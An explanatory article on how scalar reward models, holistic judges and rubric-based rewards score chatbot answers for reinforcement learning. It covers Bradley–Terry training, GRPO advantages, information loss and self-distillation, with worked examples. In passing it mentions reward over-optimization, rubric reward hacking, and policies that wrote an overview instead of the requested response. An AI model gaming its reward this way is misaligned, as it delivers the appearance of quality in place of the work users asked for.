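# Scalar reward models and rubric-based supervision for training chatbots on open-ended instructions

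## How do a scalar reward model and a rubric each score an answer for training?

A chatbot begins as a large language model, a program that has learned to continue text. Developers then refine it, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model answers users' requests, something scores the answers, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. A script can score a sum by comparing it with a known answer, or code by running tests. But most requests, such as those for a travel plan or a letter of condolence, have no answer key because a response can be good in many different ways, so they need another source of scores.

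A scalar reward model is a neural network that reads a request and an answer and returns one number for the answer's overall quality. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually with weights. A grader, usually another language model, checks the answer against each criterion, and a rule converts the verdicts into a reward.

A rubric reward usually reaches the policy as one number per answer, just like the output of a scalar reward model. The two methods differ in how they produce that number. Much of the literature instead contrasts one number with many, as the names suggest. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, fault conventional training for relying on scalar rewards, but their basic formula for a rubric reward is a weighted sum, which is also a scalar.

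### From comparisons to a score

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reprints a request from a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. Each should come from a different culture and period, with a short note on its historical significance and puzzling origins. Suppose the policy gives a decent answer, but two of its five artifacts come from the same Egyptian dynasty and it ends with an irrelevant paragraph on ticket prices.

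A reward model must be trained on comparisons between answers before it can score one. The classic method comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. Nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and the training set covered some 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the labels were fairly noisy. A language model can make the comparisons instead of contractors.

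The Bradley–Terry model connects these pairs to scores. It makes the probability of preferring one answer depend on the difference between the two answers' scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, and $r$ is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the network until the preferences in the data come out as probable as possible. For each pair of a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, that means making this loss small:

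$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the network scores the chosen answer two points higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13 and the training step changes little. If it scores the chosen answer two points lower, the loss is about 2.13 and the training step moves the two scores strongly towards the right order.

A scalar reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer. This layer converts the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a single number instead of predicting the next word. OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, partly to save computing power and partly because training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

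Only the differences between scores are meaningful, because adding ten points to every score would leave every predicted preference unchanged. A score of 1.7 for the curator's answer can therefore be judged only against the score of another answer to the same request. OpenAI set the zero point by convention, shifting all scores so that the contractors' own demonstration answers averaged zero. Some later reward models also learn from the size of a preference. *UltraFeedback* (2023), which presents a dataset of AI ratings, uses a training loss that includes a margin for the gap between two answers' ratings wherever the data contain one.

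### The other "scalar reward"

Many papers that compare rubrics with a single overall score use a holistic judge instead of training a reward model. A holistic judge is an ordinary language model prompted to rate an answer, often from 1 to 10, or to pick the better of two. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) treats the trained reward model and the prompted judge as two ways to approximate the same unseen quality function. The reward model's standard comes from the comparisons in its training data, while the judge's comes from whatever the language model already associates with a good answer, plus a few lines of instruction.

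Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, adds a set-up where the judge is also given a reference answer written by an expert or a stronger model. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained policies against judges with and without a reference answer. Their "Direct-Likert" judge was given the request and the answer and rated the answer from 1 to 10, which they rescaled to between 0 and 1. Their "Reference-Likert" judge did the same but was also given a reference answer. They did not train a policy against a Bradley–Terry reward model.

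*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, a 2025 paper from researchers at Apple, compares a rubric with two trained reward models, Skywork (27 billion parameters) and ArmoRM (8 billion), and separately with a prompted judge that gives one overall score from 0 to 100. A claim that rubrics beat "scalar rewards" may therefore refer to a trained model, a prompted judge or both, and beating one does not imply beating the other.

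### The rubric

The rubric that accompanies the curator's request in Lambert's book has ten items. In shortened form, a good answer:

1. names exactly five distinct artifacts;
2. takes each from a different culture and period;
3. describes the historical significance of each;
4. describes what is mysterious about each;
5. conveys a sense of intrigue that suits the exhibition;
6. is clear, accurate and well organised;
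7. leaves out unnecessary detail;
8. uses engaging language;
9. makes each example add something new;
10. keeps a consistent style and format.

Tags mark the concrete demands near the top as "hard rules" and the last five items as "principles". To compute a score, a developer has to turn such tags into numbers. Suppose each of the first five items weighs 3 and each of the last five weighs 1, for a total of 20.

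The grader now goes through the list. The two Egyptian pieces fail item 2 and the ticket prices fail item 7; everything else passes. Gunjal and colleagues combine such verdicts with a normalized weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

The weight of criterion $j$ is $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The curator's answer gets 16 of 20 points, so its reward is 0.8. Dividing by the total weight puts the rewards for all requests on the same scale from 0 to 1, whether a request's rubric has seven items or twenty.

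A verdict can be a number rather than a strict yes or no. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, each item is a yes/no question, but the grader scores the answer from 0 to 100, and the researchers average 25 such scores to reduce noise. Because language models are poor at counting letters or spotting required keywords, the researchers had a model write a small checking program for items of that kind and averaged the program's result, 0 or 100, with the grader's score.

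Some criteria describe faults. A rubric for the curator might include "presents a known forgery as genuine" with a weight of −2. The plain formula copes badly with this, because the negative weight shrinks the denominator: a flawless answer would score 20/18, which is more than 1. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a version that stays between 0 and 1:

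$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_j>0} w_j\, c_j + \sum_{w_j<0} |w_j|\,(1-c_j)}{\sum_j |w_j|}$$

An answer now earns points for avoiding a fault. The curator's answer gets 18/22, or 0.82, if it contains no forgery and 16/22, or 0.73, if it does. Rewording the item as "presents no known forgery as genuine" and giving it a weight of +2 would produce the same scores. Gunjal and colleagues phrase pitfalls positively in this way and weight them at 0.9, compared with 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones.

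The sums above use explicit aggregation, in which the grader judges each criterion separately and a formula combines the verdicts into a score. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes summing or averaging as the default. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) instead proposes estimating an answer's quality statistically from the pattern of verdicts, which also gives each answer a single number.

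In implicit aggregation, the judge receives the whole rubric, including the weights, and gives one overall rating, which Gunjal and colleagues again collect on a 1–10 scale. This is holistic judging with a rubric in the prompt, so when a policy trained this way does well, its success comes from showing the judge the criteria, not from scoring each item separately. Liu, Jin and colleagues, in *The Rules of the Game*, point out that this method is simpler and can take less computation, but hides how much each item contributed. With 16 answers per request and 7 to 20 criteria, the figures in *Rubrics as Rewards*, explicit aggregation takes 112 to 320 verdicts per request, while implicit aggregation takes 16 ratings.

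**General criteria and criteria for one prompt.** Items 6 to 10 of the curator's rubric would suit almost any request, while items 1 to 5 make sense only for this one. Some methods use only general criteria. In one comparison, Gunjal and colleagues apply the same short list of equally weighted criteria, such as conciseness and correctness, to every prompt. In their main method, a language model uses a reference answer to write 7 to 20 new criteria for each prompt. The Apple researchers combine both kinds by generating a checklist for each instruction and adding one universal item, that the response should address the request directly and in a fitting tone. They added this item after noticing that policies trained on checklists alone sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself.

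### How the field got here

Rubrics came into chatbot training in stages. In 2022, InstructGPT made reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with its single learned score, the standard method. The same year, Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaced part of the human feedback with AI feedback guided by a fixed set of written principles, the same for every request. Researchers then began to split the single score by attribute. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) describes separate reward models for different categories of error, and the UltraFeedback method has a judge rate each answer for instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty. Prompt-specific criteria first spread as a way to test models. For HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations, according to *From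 Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026). From 2025 on, *Rubrics as Rewards* and the Apple checklist paper turned such criteria into training rewards. Wolfe doubts that any single paper deserves the credit, since judge prompts had been growing more detailed for years.

### From the reward to the policy

A training algorithm then uses the score, whether it came from a reward model or a rubric. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which needs a second network to estimate the expected reward. OpenAI also subtracted a penalty from the reward when the policy drifted from its starting point. The penalty guards against reward over-optimization, in which further training raises the reward but no longer improves the answers.

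Most of the rubric studies use a leaner relative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in their DeepSeekMath paper. GRPO does without the second network. The policy writes several answers to the same request, and the group's own average serves as the expectation. Each answer then receives an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

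Suppose the policy writes four answers for the curator and the rubric scores them with the weights from before.

| Answer | Items failed | Points kept | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five artifacts, two from one Egyptian dynasty, plus ticket prices | 2, 7 | 16 of 20 | 0.8 | +1.4 |
| A dry list of four artifacts, with nothing on their mysteries | 1, 4, 5, 8 | 10 of 20 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Five artifacts in a rambling, repetitive text, two from one culture, no history | 2, 3, 6, 7, 9, 10 | 10 of 20 | 0.5 | 0 |
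| A moody essay about a single lost city | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10 | 4 of 20 | 0.2 | −1.4 |

The mean is 0.5, and the squared distances from it are 0.09, 0, 0 and 0.09. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) defines the standard deviation by dividing their sum by the number of answers and taking the square root, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.21 and advantages of +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Some software divides by one less than the number of answers, which shrinks the outer advantages to about ±1.2. According to *OR Else* (2026), the estimate depends on this convention, the size of the group and the spread of its rewards.

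The update raises the probability of every word in the first answer, including the ticket prices, and lowers the probability of every word in the last. The two middle answers have exactly average scores, so their rewards don't push the policy in either direction, even though they failed on different items. Moving a word's probability past a set limit brings no further benefit, which keeps a single step from changing the policy too much.

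If a reward model scored the same four answers 5, 2, 2 and −1, from the top of the table down, the advantages would be identical, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread removes the scale. The denominator in the rubric formula has no effect on this kind of update for the same reason, since all four answers share one rubric and therefore one denominator, which cancels.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduces DPO, a shorter method that uses a reward only to decide which of two answers is better. Training then raises the policy's probability of the better answer relative to the other, using a loss derived from the Bradley–Terry model. The size of the gap in reward does not affect the loss.

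To train their policies, the Apple researchers had the policy write two answers to each instruction, scored both against the checklist, and labeled the one with the higher weighted average "chosen". They kept only the 40% of pairs with the widest gap on at least one criterion, reasoning that the policy would learn little from near-equal answers. For the trained reward models in their comparison, they kept the 40% with the widest gap in overall score.

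## How much information does each signal carry, and how much reaches the model?

Information about quality passes through four stages before it changes the policy. First, people or models record what counts as good by labeling comparisons or writing a rubric. Second, a reward model, judge or grader assesses an answer. Third, the assessment is reduced to a single reward. Fourth, the training algorithm turns the rewards for a group of answers into an update. Information can be lost at every stage, so a rubric that starts with more information than a set of comparisons may not deliver more to the policy.

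### What the labels and the rubric contain

A bit is the amount of information that settles a yes/no question whose answers are equally likely. A label that picks the better of two responses therefore carries at most one bit, and it doesn't record the reason for the choice. Suppose a user asks for a weekend plan in Lisbon for a family that includes a wheelchair user and a vegetarian. A contractor may prefer plan A to plan B for its price, its lack of stairs or its livelier prose, and the label is the same in each case.

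Real labels carry less than a full bit. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time, the rate expected if each of them independently picked the better answer 84% of the time. A label that accurate carries about 0.36 bits. Pairs taken from one ranking also carry overlapping information. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so a complete ranking holds at most 18.5 bits even though it yields 36 pairs.

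Each label carries at most one bit, but a reward model trained on tens of thousands of labels can learn much more, such as that people like plans they can afford. It still has to infer the reasons for people's preferences, and it can get them wrong. If the accessible plans in the data also tend to be longer, the comparisons alone may not be enough to tell whether the contractors preferred them for their accessibility or their length.

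A rubric for the Lisbon request gives the reasons directly. Take four yes/no criteria:

- the plan stays within the stated budget (weight 3);
- every stop has step-free access (weight 3);
- every dinner is at a restaurant with vegetarian dishes (weight 2);
- the plan gives travel times between stops (weight 2).

A rubric leaves out any criterion its author forgot. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) treats the true reward as a function of latent criteria and argues for eliciting all of them. A plan that sends the family to a museum on a day it is closed could score full marks on the four criteria above. A contractor comparing two plans might well notice the mistake and choose the other one. A comparison can therefore reflect anything the labeler notices, but it conveys very little about any of it, whereas a rubric gives specific information about only the few criteria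 it lists.

### What the judgment adds

The grader now reads a plan and returns four verdicts, which carry at most four bits. A holistic judge's rating from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3. Gunjal and colleagues use 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, which raises the maximum to between 7 and 20 bits, but actual rubrics carry less. A criterion that every answer meets adds nothing to a comparison of those answers, and two criteria that nearly always pass or fail together add little more than one. *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures both effects within each group of answers and shifts weight towards criteria that vary and don't duplicate others.

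Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, give the fullest account of what separate verdicts buy. Their reward is the usual normalized weighted sum, and one of their arguments for it concerns noise. If the grader's errors on the criteria are independent, average out to zero and all have variance $\tau^2$, then the error in the reward has variance

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{W^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}.$$

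Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, $W$ is the total weight, and $M_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of criteria. For the Lisbon rubric, $M_{\text{eff}}$ is 100/26, or 3.85, so the typical error in the reward is about half the typical error in one verdict. Four equal weights would give 4, while weights of 7, 1, 1 and 1 would give only 1.9, because one verdict would determine most of the reward.

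The effective number of 3.85 for the Lisbon rubric depends on the errors being independent. If each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would drop to about 1.6. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that shared errors do not average away, and their set-up makes shared errors likely because one judge call scores all the criteria of an answer together. A confident tone, for example, may lead the judge to score every criterion too generously.

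Holistic ratings can also be averaged. If a single rating is no noisier than a single verdict, averaging four independent ratings of the same plan would reduce random error slightly more than the four weighted verdicts do. The stronger case for a rubric here is that a narrow question, such as whether the plan gives travel times, may be easier to answer correctly than "how good is this plan?" The formula can't establish that, because the size of the grader's errors is an input to it.

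### Facts that only one judge has

In the experiments of Bhattarai and colleagues, the judge also had information unrelated to the format of the reward, because it could see the relevant source passage when scoring each answer. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered from memory during training. A language model had written the questions and rubrics from roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The policy's share of the available points on held-out questions rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, compared with 41.8% for ordinary fine-tuning on question–answer pairs from the same collection. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy rose by 8 to 9 percentage points, with smaller gains in mathematics.

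These are large gains for one training run, but the researchers did not train a policy against a holistic judge that could read the same passage. We therefore can't tell how much of the gain came from the list of criteria and how much came from the facts in the passage.

The same problem arises whenever someone writes a rubric from a reference answer. Suppose the reference plan for Lisbon mentions that the lift at one viewpoint is out of service, and the rubric includes this as a criterion. A grader using the rubric will catch plans that send a wheelchair user there, but a holistic judge who hasn't been told about the lift will not. If the rubric-trained policy then writes better plans, the improvement may come from the information about the lift rather than from the rubric's structure. To isolate the effect of structure, an experimenter has to give the holistic judge the reference answer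 too, as Gunjal and colleagues did with one of their judges.

### From four verdicts to one number

The four Lisbon verdicts can come out in 16 patterns, but their weighted sum has only nine possible values.

| Total out of 10 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns with that total | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Any plan that meets one of the heavier criteria and one of the lighter ones gets 5 points. One such plan is affordable and feeds the vegetarian, but includes stairs that the wheelchair user can't climb. Another is step-free throughout and gives all the travel times, but costs twice the budget. The two plans receive the same reward although they share no faults. If all 16 patterns of verdicts were equally likely, the verdicts would carry four bits of information and the total exactly three.

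Bhattarai and colleagues describe the reward as a projection of the list of criterion scores onto one fixed direction, which discards any difference between lists that is perpendicular to that direction. They nevertheless claim that a rubric has finer resolution than a pass/fail check, because it can produce a separate reward level for each pattern of verdicts, provided no two patterns have the same total, while the check produces only two levels.

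The claim holds against a pass/fail check. A check that demands all four criteria would give zero to both a plan with 8 points and a plan with none, while the rubric scores the 8-point plan higher. Early in training, when the policy rarely writes a perfect plan, nearly every answer would fail the check and GRPO would have no score differences to learn from.

The rubric doesn't have more levels than the other alternatives. A judge rating from 1 to 10 has ten levels, one more than the Lisbon rubric, and a trained reward model returns a real number, which can take many more values. Chen and colleagues criticize reward models and holistic judges for collapsing quality into coarse signals, but for a reward model "coarse" cannot mean "few possible values". Its weakness, if it has one, must lie in what the number tracks. If a reward model scores two plans a tenth of a point apart, the difference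 might reflect how the plans deal with stairs, or it might reflect the adjectives they use.

The policy would not learn which criteria an answer failed even if the reward had more levels. With weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8 on four pass/fail criteria, each of the 16 possible patterns of verdicts would have its own total, so a person could work out the verdicts from the reward. But GRPO uses the total only to set how strongly it encourages or discourages the whole answer.

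### What the update keeps

GRPO also discards information when it compares each reward with the group's average. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, a group of two answers with two yes/no rewards that GRPO adds up. Totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. Totals of 0 and 2, or 1 and 2, give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. Equal totals give advantages of zero. In a group of two, then, the policy learns only which answer was better, even from a long rubric. A comparison label provides the same information, while larger groups retain more.

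Some GRPO variants skip the division by the standard deviation. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoCA*, show that in this case the advantage of answer $i$ splits exactly into one credit per criterion:

$$A_i = \sum_j A_{ij}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{w_j\,(z_{ij} - \bar z_j)}{W}$$

Here all weights are positive, $z_{ij}$ is 1 if answer $i$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not, and $\bar z_j$ is the share of the group that meets criterion $j$. An answer earns positive credit for meeting a criterion and negative credit for missing it, and the credit is larger when the rest of the group did the opposite. Suppose the policy writes four Lisbon plans that happen to match the four patterns worth 5 points. Half of the plans meet each criterion, so the credits are:

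| Plan | Budget | Step-free | Vegetarian | Travel times | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.15 | −0.15 | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| B | +0.15 | −0.15 | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |
| C | −0.15 | +0.15 | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| D | −0.15 | +0.15 | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |

The grader has delivered 16 verdicts, and the rewards give the policy no push in any direction.

Complete ties of this kind are a minority in practice. In *RELAY*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) sampled eight answers to each medical prompt from an untrained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and found that all eight scores tied in 10.9% of the groups. About a third of those groups tied at a score above zero, meaning the answers met at least some criteria.

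Partial cancellation seems to be more common. *CriPO* (Xia, Yang et al., 2026) gives an example with four criteria weighted 3, 3, 1 and 1. The best answer meets both heavy criteria and scores 6. Two answers meet one heavy criterion and the third criterion, and score 4 each. The last answer meets one heavy criterion and scores 3. The average is 4.25, so the update discourages both answers that scored 4, which are the only ones that meet the third criterion. The paper calls this a suppressed criterion. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, more than 25% of the prompts had at least one suppressed criterion throughout the run. No answer in the example meets the fourth criterion, so the group contains no instance of that behavior to reinforce.

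Suppressing a criterion in one group doesn't necessarily do lasting harm. Meeting the third criterion still raises the reward when all else is equal, so over many groups the updates should favor it on average, though learning is slower and noisier. But if good behavior on one criterion usually comes with bad behavior on a more heavily weighted one, the policy may keep learning to avoid both.

A further loss comes from giving every word of an answer the same advantage, as happened with the curator's ticket prices.

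### Keeping the criteria apart

Computing a separate advantage for each criterion changes nothing by itself, because the centered advantages add up to the ordinary one, as the equation above shows. It can help only if the separate advantages are modified before they are summed.

In GDPO, Liu and colleagues divide each reward's advantages by that reward's own standard deviation and then add them. With yes/no criteria, this amounts to changing the weights. A criterion that one answer in eight meets has a standard deviation of 0.33, compared with 0.5 for one that half meet, so its weight relative to the more common success rises by a factor of about 1.5. In the two-answer case, totals of 0 and 2 now produce advantages twice as large as totals of 0 and 1. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves that adding rewards before normalizing maps many different combinations to the same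 advantages, and that normalizing them separately does not do so in general.

"In general" allows for exceptions, such as the tied Lisbon plans. Half of the plans meet each criterion, so all four standard deviations are equal and the credits still cancel. The credits also cancel in Liu and colleagues' own example of a tie that their method is supposed to resolve, in which three answers each earn exactly one of two rewards. The separate advantages are nonzero, but they are equal and opposite, so they sum to zero.

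GDPO beat GRPO at tool calling, mathematics and coding, with up to 6.3% higher accuracy on the AIME mathematics contest. These tasks combine a few very different rewards, such as correctness and length. *PAPO* (2026) uses a related design for problems with a checkable result. It normalizes the correctness reward over the whole group and the rubric reward only among the correct answers, then adds the two.

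The gain was much smaller on open-ended requests. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,560 general prompts, with three to five criteria each, and averaged the scores on four chat and writing benchmarks. GRPO scored 54.77 and GDPO 55.62. In their own method, a judge compares every pair of the eight answers to a prompt under every criterion. The method scored 59.83 when it combined the resulting win rates in a weighted average, with weights adjusted to each group of answers, and 63.02 when it combined them in a different way. Much of the improvement therefore came from better judgments rather than from how they were combined. The method required 28 comparisons per criterion instead of eight verdicts. The same model judged both the training answers and the benchmarks.

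*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups the criteria into broader capabilities, such as causal explanation or experimental design, then computes an advantage for each and gives extra credit for the one where the policy is weakest. For some attempts, it also includes the relevant criteria in the policy's prompt. Compared with a baseline that already standardizes each criterion separately, Qwen3-4B trained this way gained 2.55 points on ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions, and 0.08 on held-out questions from the dataset it trained on. In an ablation on 128 development questions, the full method scored 55.4 and the baseline 54.3, but removing either the extra credit or the prompting lowered the score to about 48.4. The two parts seem to depend on each other, so the seven-point drop from removing one doesn't measure what that part contributes by itself.

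Other methods assign credit to particular words. For a suppressed criterion, Xia and colleagues show a copy of the policy the answer and instruct it to remove what satisfied the criterion. Words to which the copy now assigns low probability presumably carried the desired behavior, so the method cancels their penalty or replaces it with a small reward. For criteria that no answer met, it trains the policy towards the predictions of a copy given those criteria. The combination beat GRPO by 2.9 points with Qwen3-1.7B and 3.3 with Qwen3-4B, averaged over five medical and science benchmarks, and took about 7% more training time. The word-level correction looks like the weaker of the two parts. It lowered the share of medical test prompts with suppressed criteria only from 25.1% to 22.7%, and 44% of the tokens it selected were punctuation, line breaks and other formatting.

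For every answer, Zhu and colleagues run the policy over the finished text with and without a criterion in the prompt and measure how much its prediction shifts at each token (a word or part of one). The tokens with the largest shifts get the largest shares of that criterion's credit, while the verdicts still determine the total credit and its sign. In the Lisbon example, most of plan A's +0.15 for the budget could go to the prices, and most of its −0.15 for access could go to the stop with the stairs, so the model can learn from the plan even though its overall advantage is zero. On seven medical and science benchmarks, this method gave Qwen3-8B an average gain of 4.2% over standard rubric training. This gain is the most direct evidence that the update wastes information already in the verdicts, because the method changes how GRPO distributes credit and leaves the rubric reward unchanged.

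### Showing the rubric to a copy of the policy

A more radical option does away with the reward. Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, start from the observation that a model writes far better answers, as measured by a rubric, when it can read the rubric first. Qwen-2.5-7B went from 33% to 78% on medical prompts. Their method tries to train this improvement into a model that sees only the prompt:

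1. The policy, here called the student, writes one answer to the prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, receives the prompt, the rubric and the student's answer.
3. At every position in the answer, the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

No grader checks the answer at any point. This approach is attractive because of the amount of feedback it gives. Rezaei and colleagues cite an argument by Kevin Lu of Thinking Machines that one reward per answer supplies a fixed number of bits regardless of length, while a target for every token supplies more bits as the answer gets longer.

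Those bits describe what the teacher would have written, however, and not whether the student's answer met the criteria. Zhu and colleagues prove that the two can diverge. To a first approximation, a small step towards the teacher changes the expected reward by the step size times

$$\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\text{student}}\!\left(R(a),\ \log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(a)}{p_{\text{student}}(a)}\right),$$

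where $a$ is a possible next token and $R(a)$ its reward. The covariance can be negative even if the teacher does better overall. Say there are two good continuations and a bad one. The student chooses them with probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30%, and the teacher with 75%, 1% and 24%. The teacher makes a good choice 76% of the time and the student 70%. But the teacher strongly dislikes the student's favorite good option and is almost neutral about the bad one. A modest step towards the teacher gives the student roughly 15%, 49% and 36%, so its share of good choices falls to 64%.

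This example describes only the start of training. A student that went on to match the teacher completely would end up at 76%. A lasting decline would need another cause, and a plausible one is that the student cannot see the rubric, so it can never fully match a teacher that can. Rezaei and colleagues found that, on the dataset's medical prompts, the student picked up about 20% of the improvement that the original model got from reading the rubric. On science prompts, it picked up about 11%.

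Other groups have tried the same idea. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) first trains a model to write the rubrics, then puts those rubrics in the teacher's prompt. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) includes self-distillation as a baseline, with a smaller budget for generated text. The table gives the average change in benchmark score relative to the untrained model. The benchmarks differ between studies, so only the two numbers within a row are comparable.

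| Study | Policy | Self-distillation alone | Reinforcement learning with a rubric reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues, medicine | four Qwen models | +6.1 | +5.9 |
| Rezaei and colleagues, science | four Qwen models | +4.9 | +4.5 |
| Gu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | +4.7 | +3.7 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | +1.4 | +4.8 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | +1.5 | +7.5 |
| Xia and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | −3.0 | +3.8 |
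| Xia and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | −4.1 | +4.9 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | −4.9 | +5.0 |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Qwen3-4B | −2.5 | +6.4 |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Qwen3-8B | −6.4 | +6.3 |

Differences in set-up probably explain part of the disagreement. Rezaei and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both froze the teacher, evaluated versions of the policy from near its peak in training, and saw average gains. In the formulas of Zhu and colleagues and Xia and colleagues, the teacher shares the policy's current weights, so the target moves as the policy changes. Xia and colleagues also evaluated after a fixed 400 steps, whereas self-distillation in the runs of Zheng and colleagues peaked between steps 20 and 185 and then declined.

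The parity that Rezaei and colleagues report also depends on the grader used for GRPO, which was GPT-4o-mini. When they trained Qwen-2.5-7B with a stronger grader, GRPO roughly matched self-distillation in medicine (36.7 against 36.8) and beat it in science (39.2 against 35.9). Self-distillation is still clearly cheaper because it needed no grader calls, while their GRPO runs needed about a million for the medical prompts and 1.6 million for the science prompts.

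Combining rubric rewards with distillation from a teacher can work better than using either alone, but timing appears to matter. When Zhu and colleagues added a distillation loss to rubric training, the average score fell from 60.3 to 56.7. Zheng and colleagues applied a distillation loss only to answers with a positive advantage and to low-scoring answers that GRPO would have ignored. They removed the teacher once the student stopped getting closer to it, between steps 122 and 171. Compared with GRPO alone, this raised scores on test questions from the training datasets by 4.6 points in medicine and 4.2 in science for the smaller model, and by 6.0 and 1.4 points for the larger one.

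Self-distillation can also be used to compare a rubric with a reference answer, because either can go into the teacher's prompt. Rezaei and colleagues replaced the rubric in the teacher's prompt with an answer that the original model had written while seeing the rubric. The medical scores of the two Qwen-2.5 students dropped from 27.4 to 25.3 and from 36.8 to 34.0. Neither version drew on facts from outside the rubric and the model, so a list of criteria seems to be the better hint, although the written answer may have missed some of the criteria. In Gu and colleagues' comparison, the reference answer had more of an advantage because it came from the dataset, while the rubric was written from the question alone by a model that had been trained with a teacher that knew the reference. Showing the teacher the rubric still gave the higher score, 70.6 against 69.7.

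## Where does a single overall score stop telling answers apart?

A single overall score can fail to separate a better answer from a worse one when both are among the best, when they resemble each other, when they have different kinds of fault, or when people want different things from an answer. A rubric total is also a single overall score, and several of the arguments against scalar reward models apply equally to it.

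### Among the best answers

As a policy improves, its reward increasingly has to separate good answers from slightly better ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculate what mistakes in this region cost. They distinguish the true reward, which nobody can observe, from the proxy, the score that training actually uses. Training trades a high proxy score against staying close to the starting policy $\pi_0$, and the best possible compromise is

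$$\pi_r(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $r$ is the proxy score, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to its starting point, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy change more. At $\beta = 0.1$, training raises the probability of an answer with a proxy score of 1 by a factor of 2.7 relative to an answer with a score of 0.9, and by a factor of 148 relative to one with a score of 0.5.

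Their Theorem 1 makes two assumptions. First, the true rewards of the starting policy's answers lie evenly between 0 and 1, so a true reward of 0.9 means that an answer beats 90% of what the policy wrote before training. Second, the proxy only reorders the answers: its scores lie just as evenly between 0 and 1, but some of them go to the wrong answers. The distance the policy moves from its starting point then depends on $\beta$ alone, and the expected true reward after training becomes a weighted average:

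$$\int_0^1 w(u)\, t(u)\, du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\, dv}.$$

Here $t(u)$ is the true reward of an answer with proxy score $u$, and the weight $w(u)$ rises steeply with $u$. The table shows the formula's result for five proxies. "Reversed" means that the proxy ranks that portion of the answers in exactly the wrong order.

| Proxy | Expected true reward at β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
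|---|---|---|
| Correct throughout | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Worst half reversed | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Best half reversed | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Best 10% reversed | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Best 10% correct, all others reversed | 0.64 | 0.99 |

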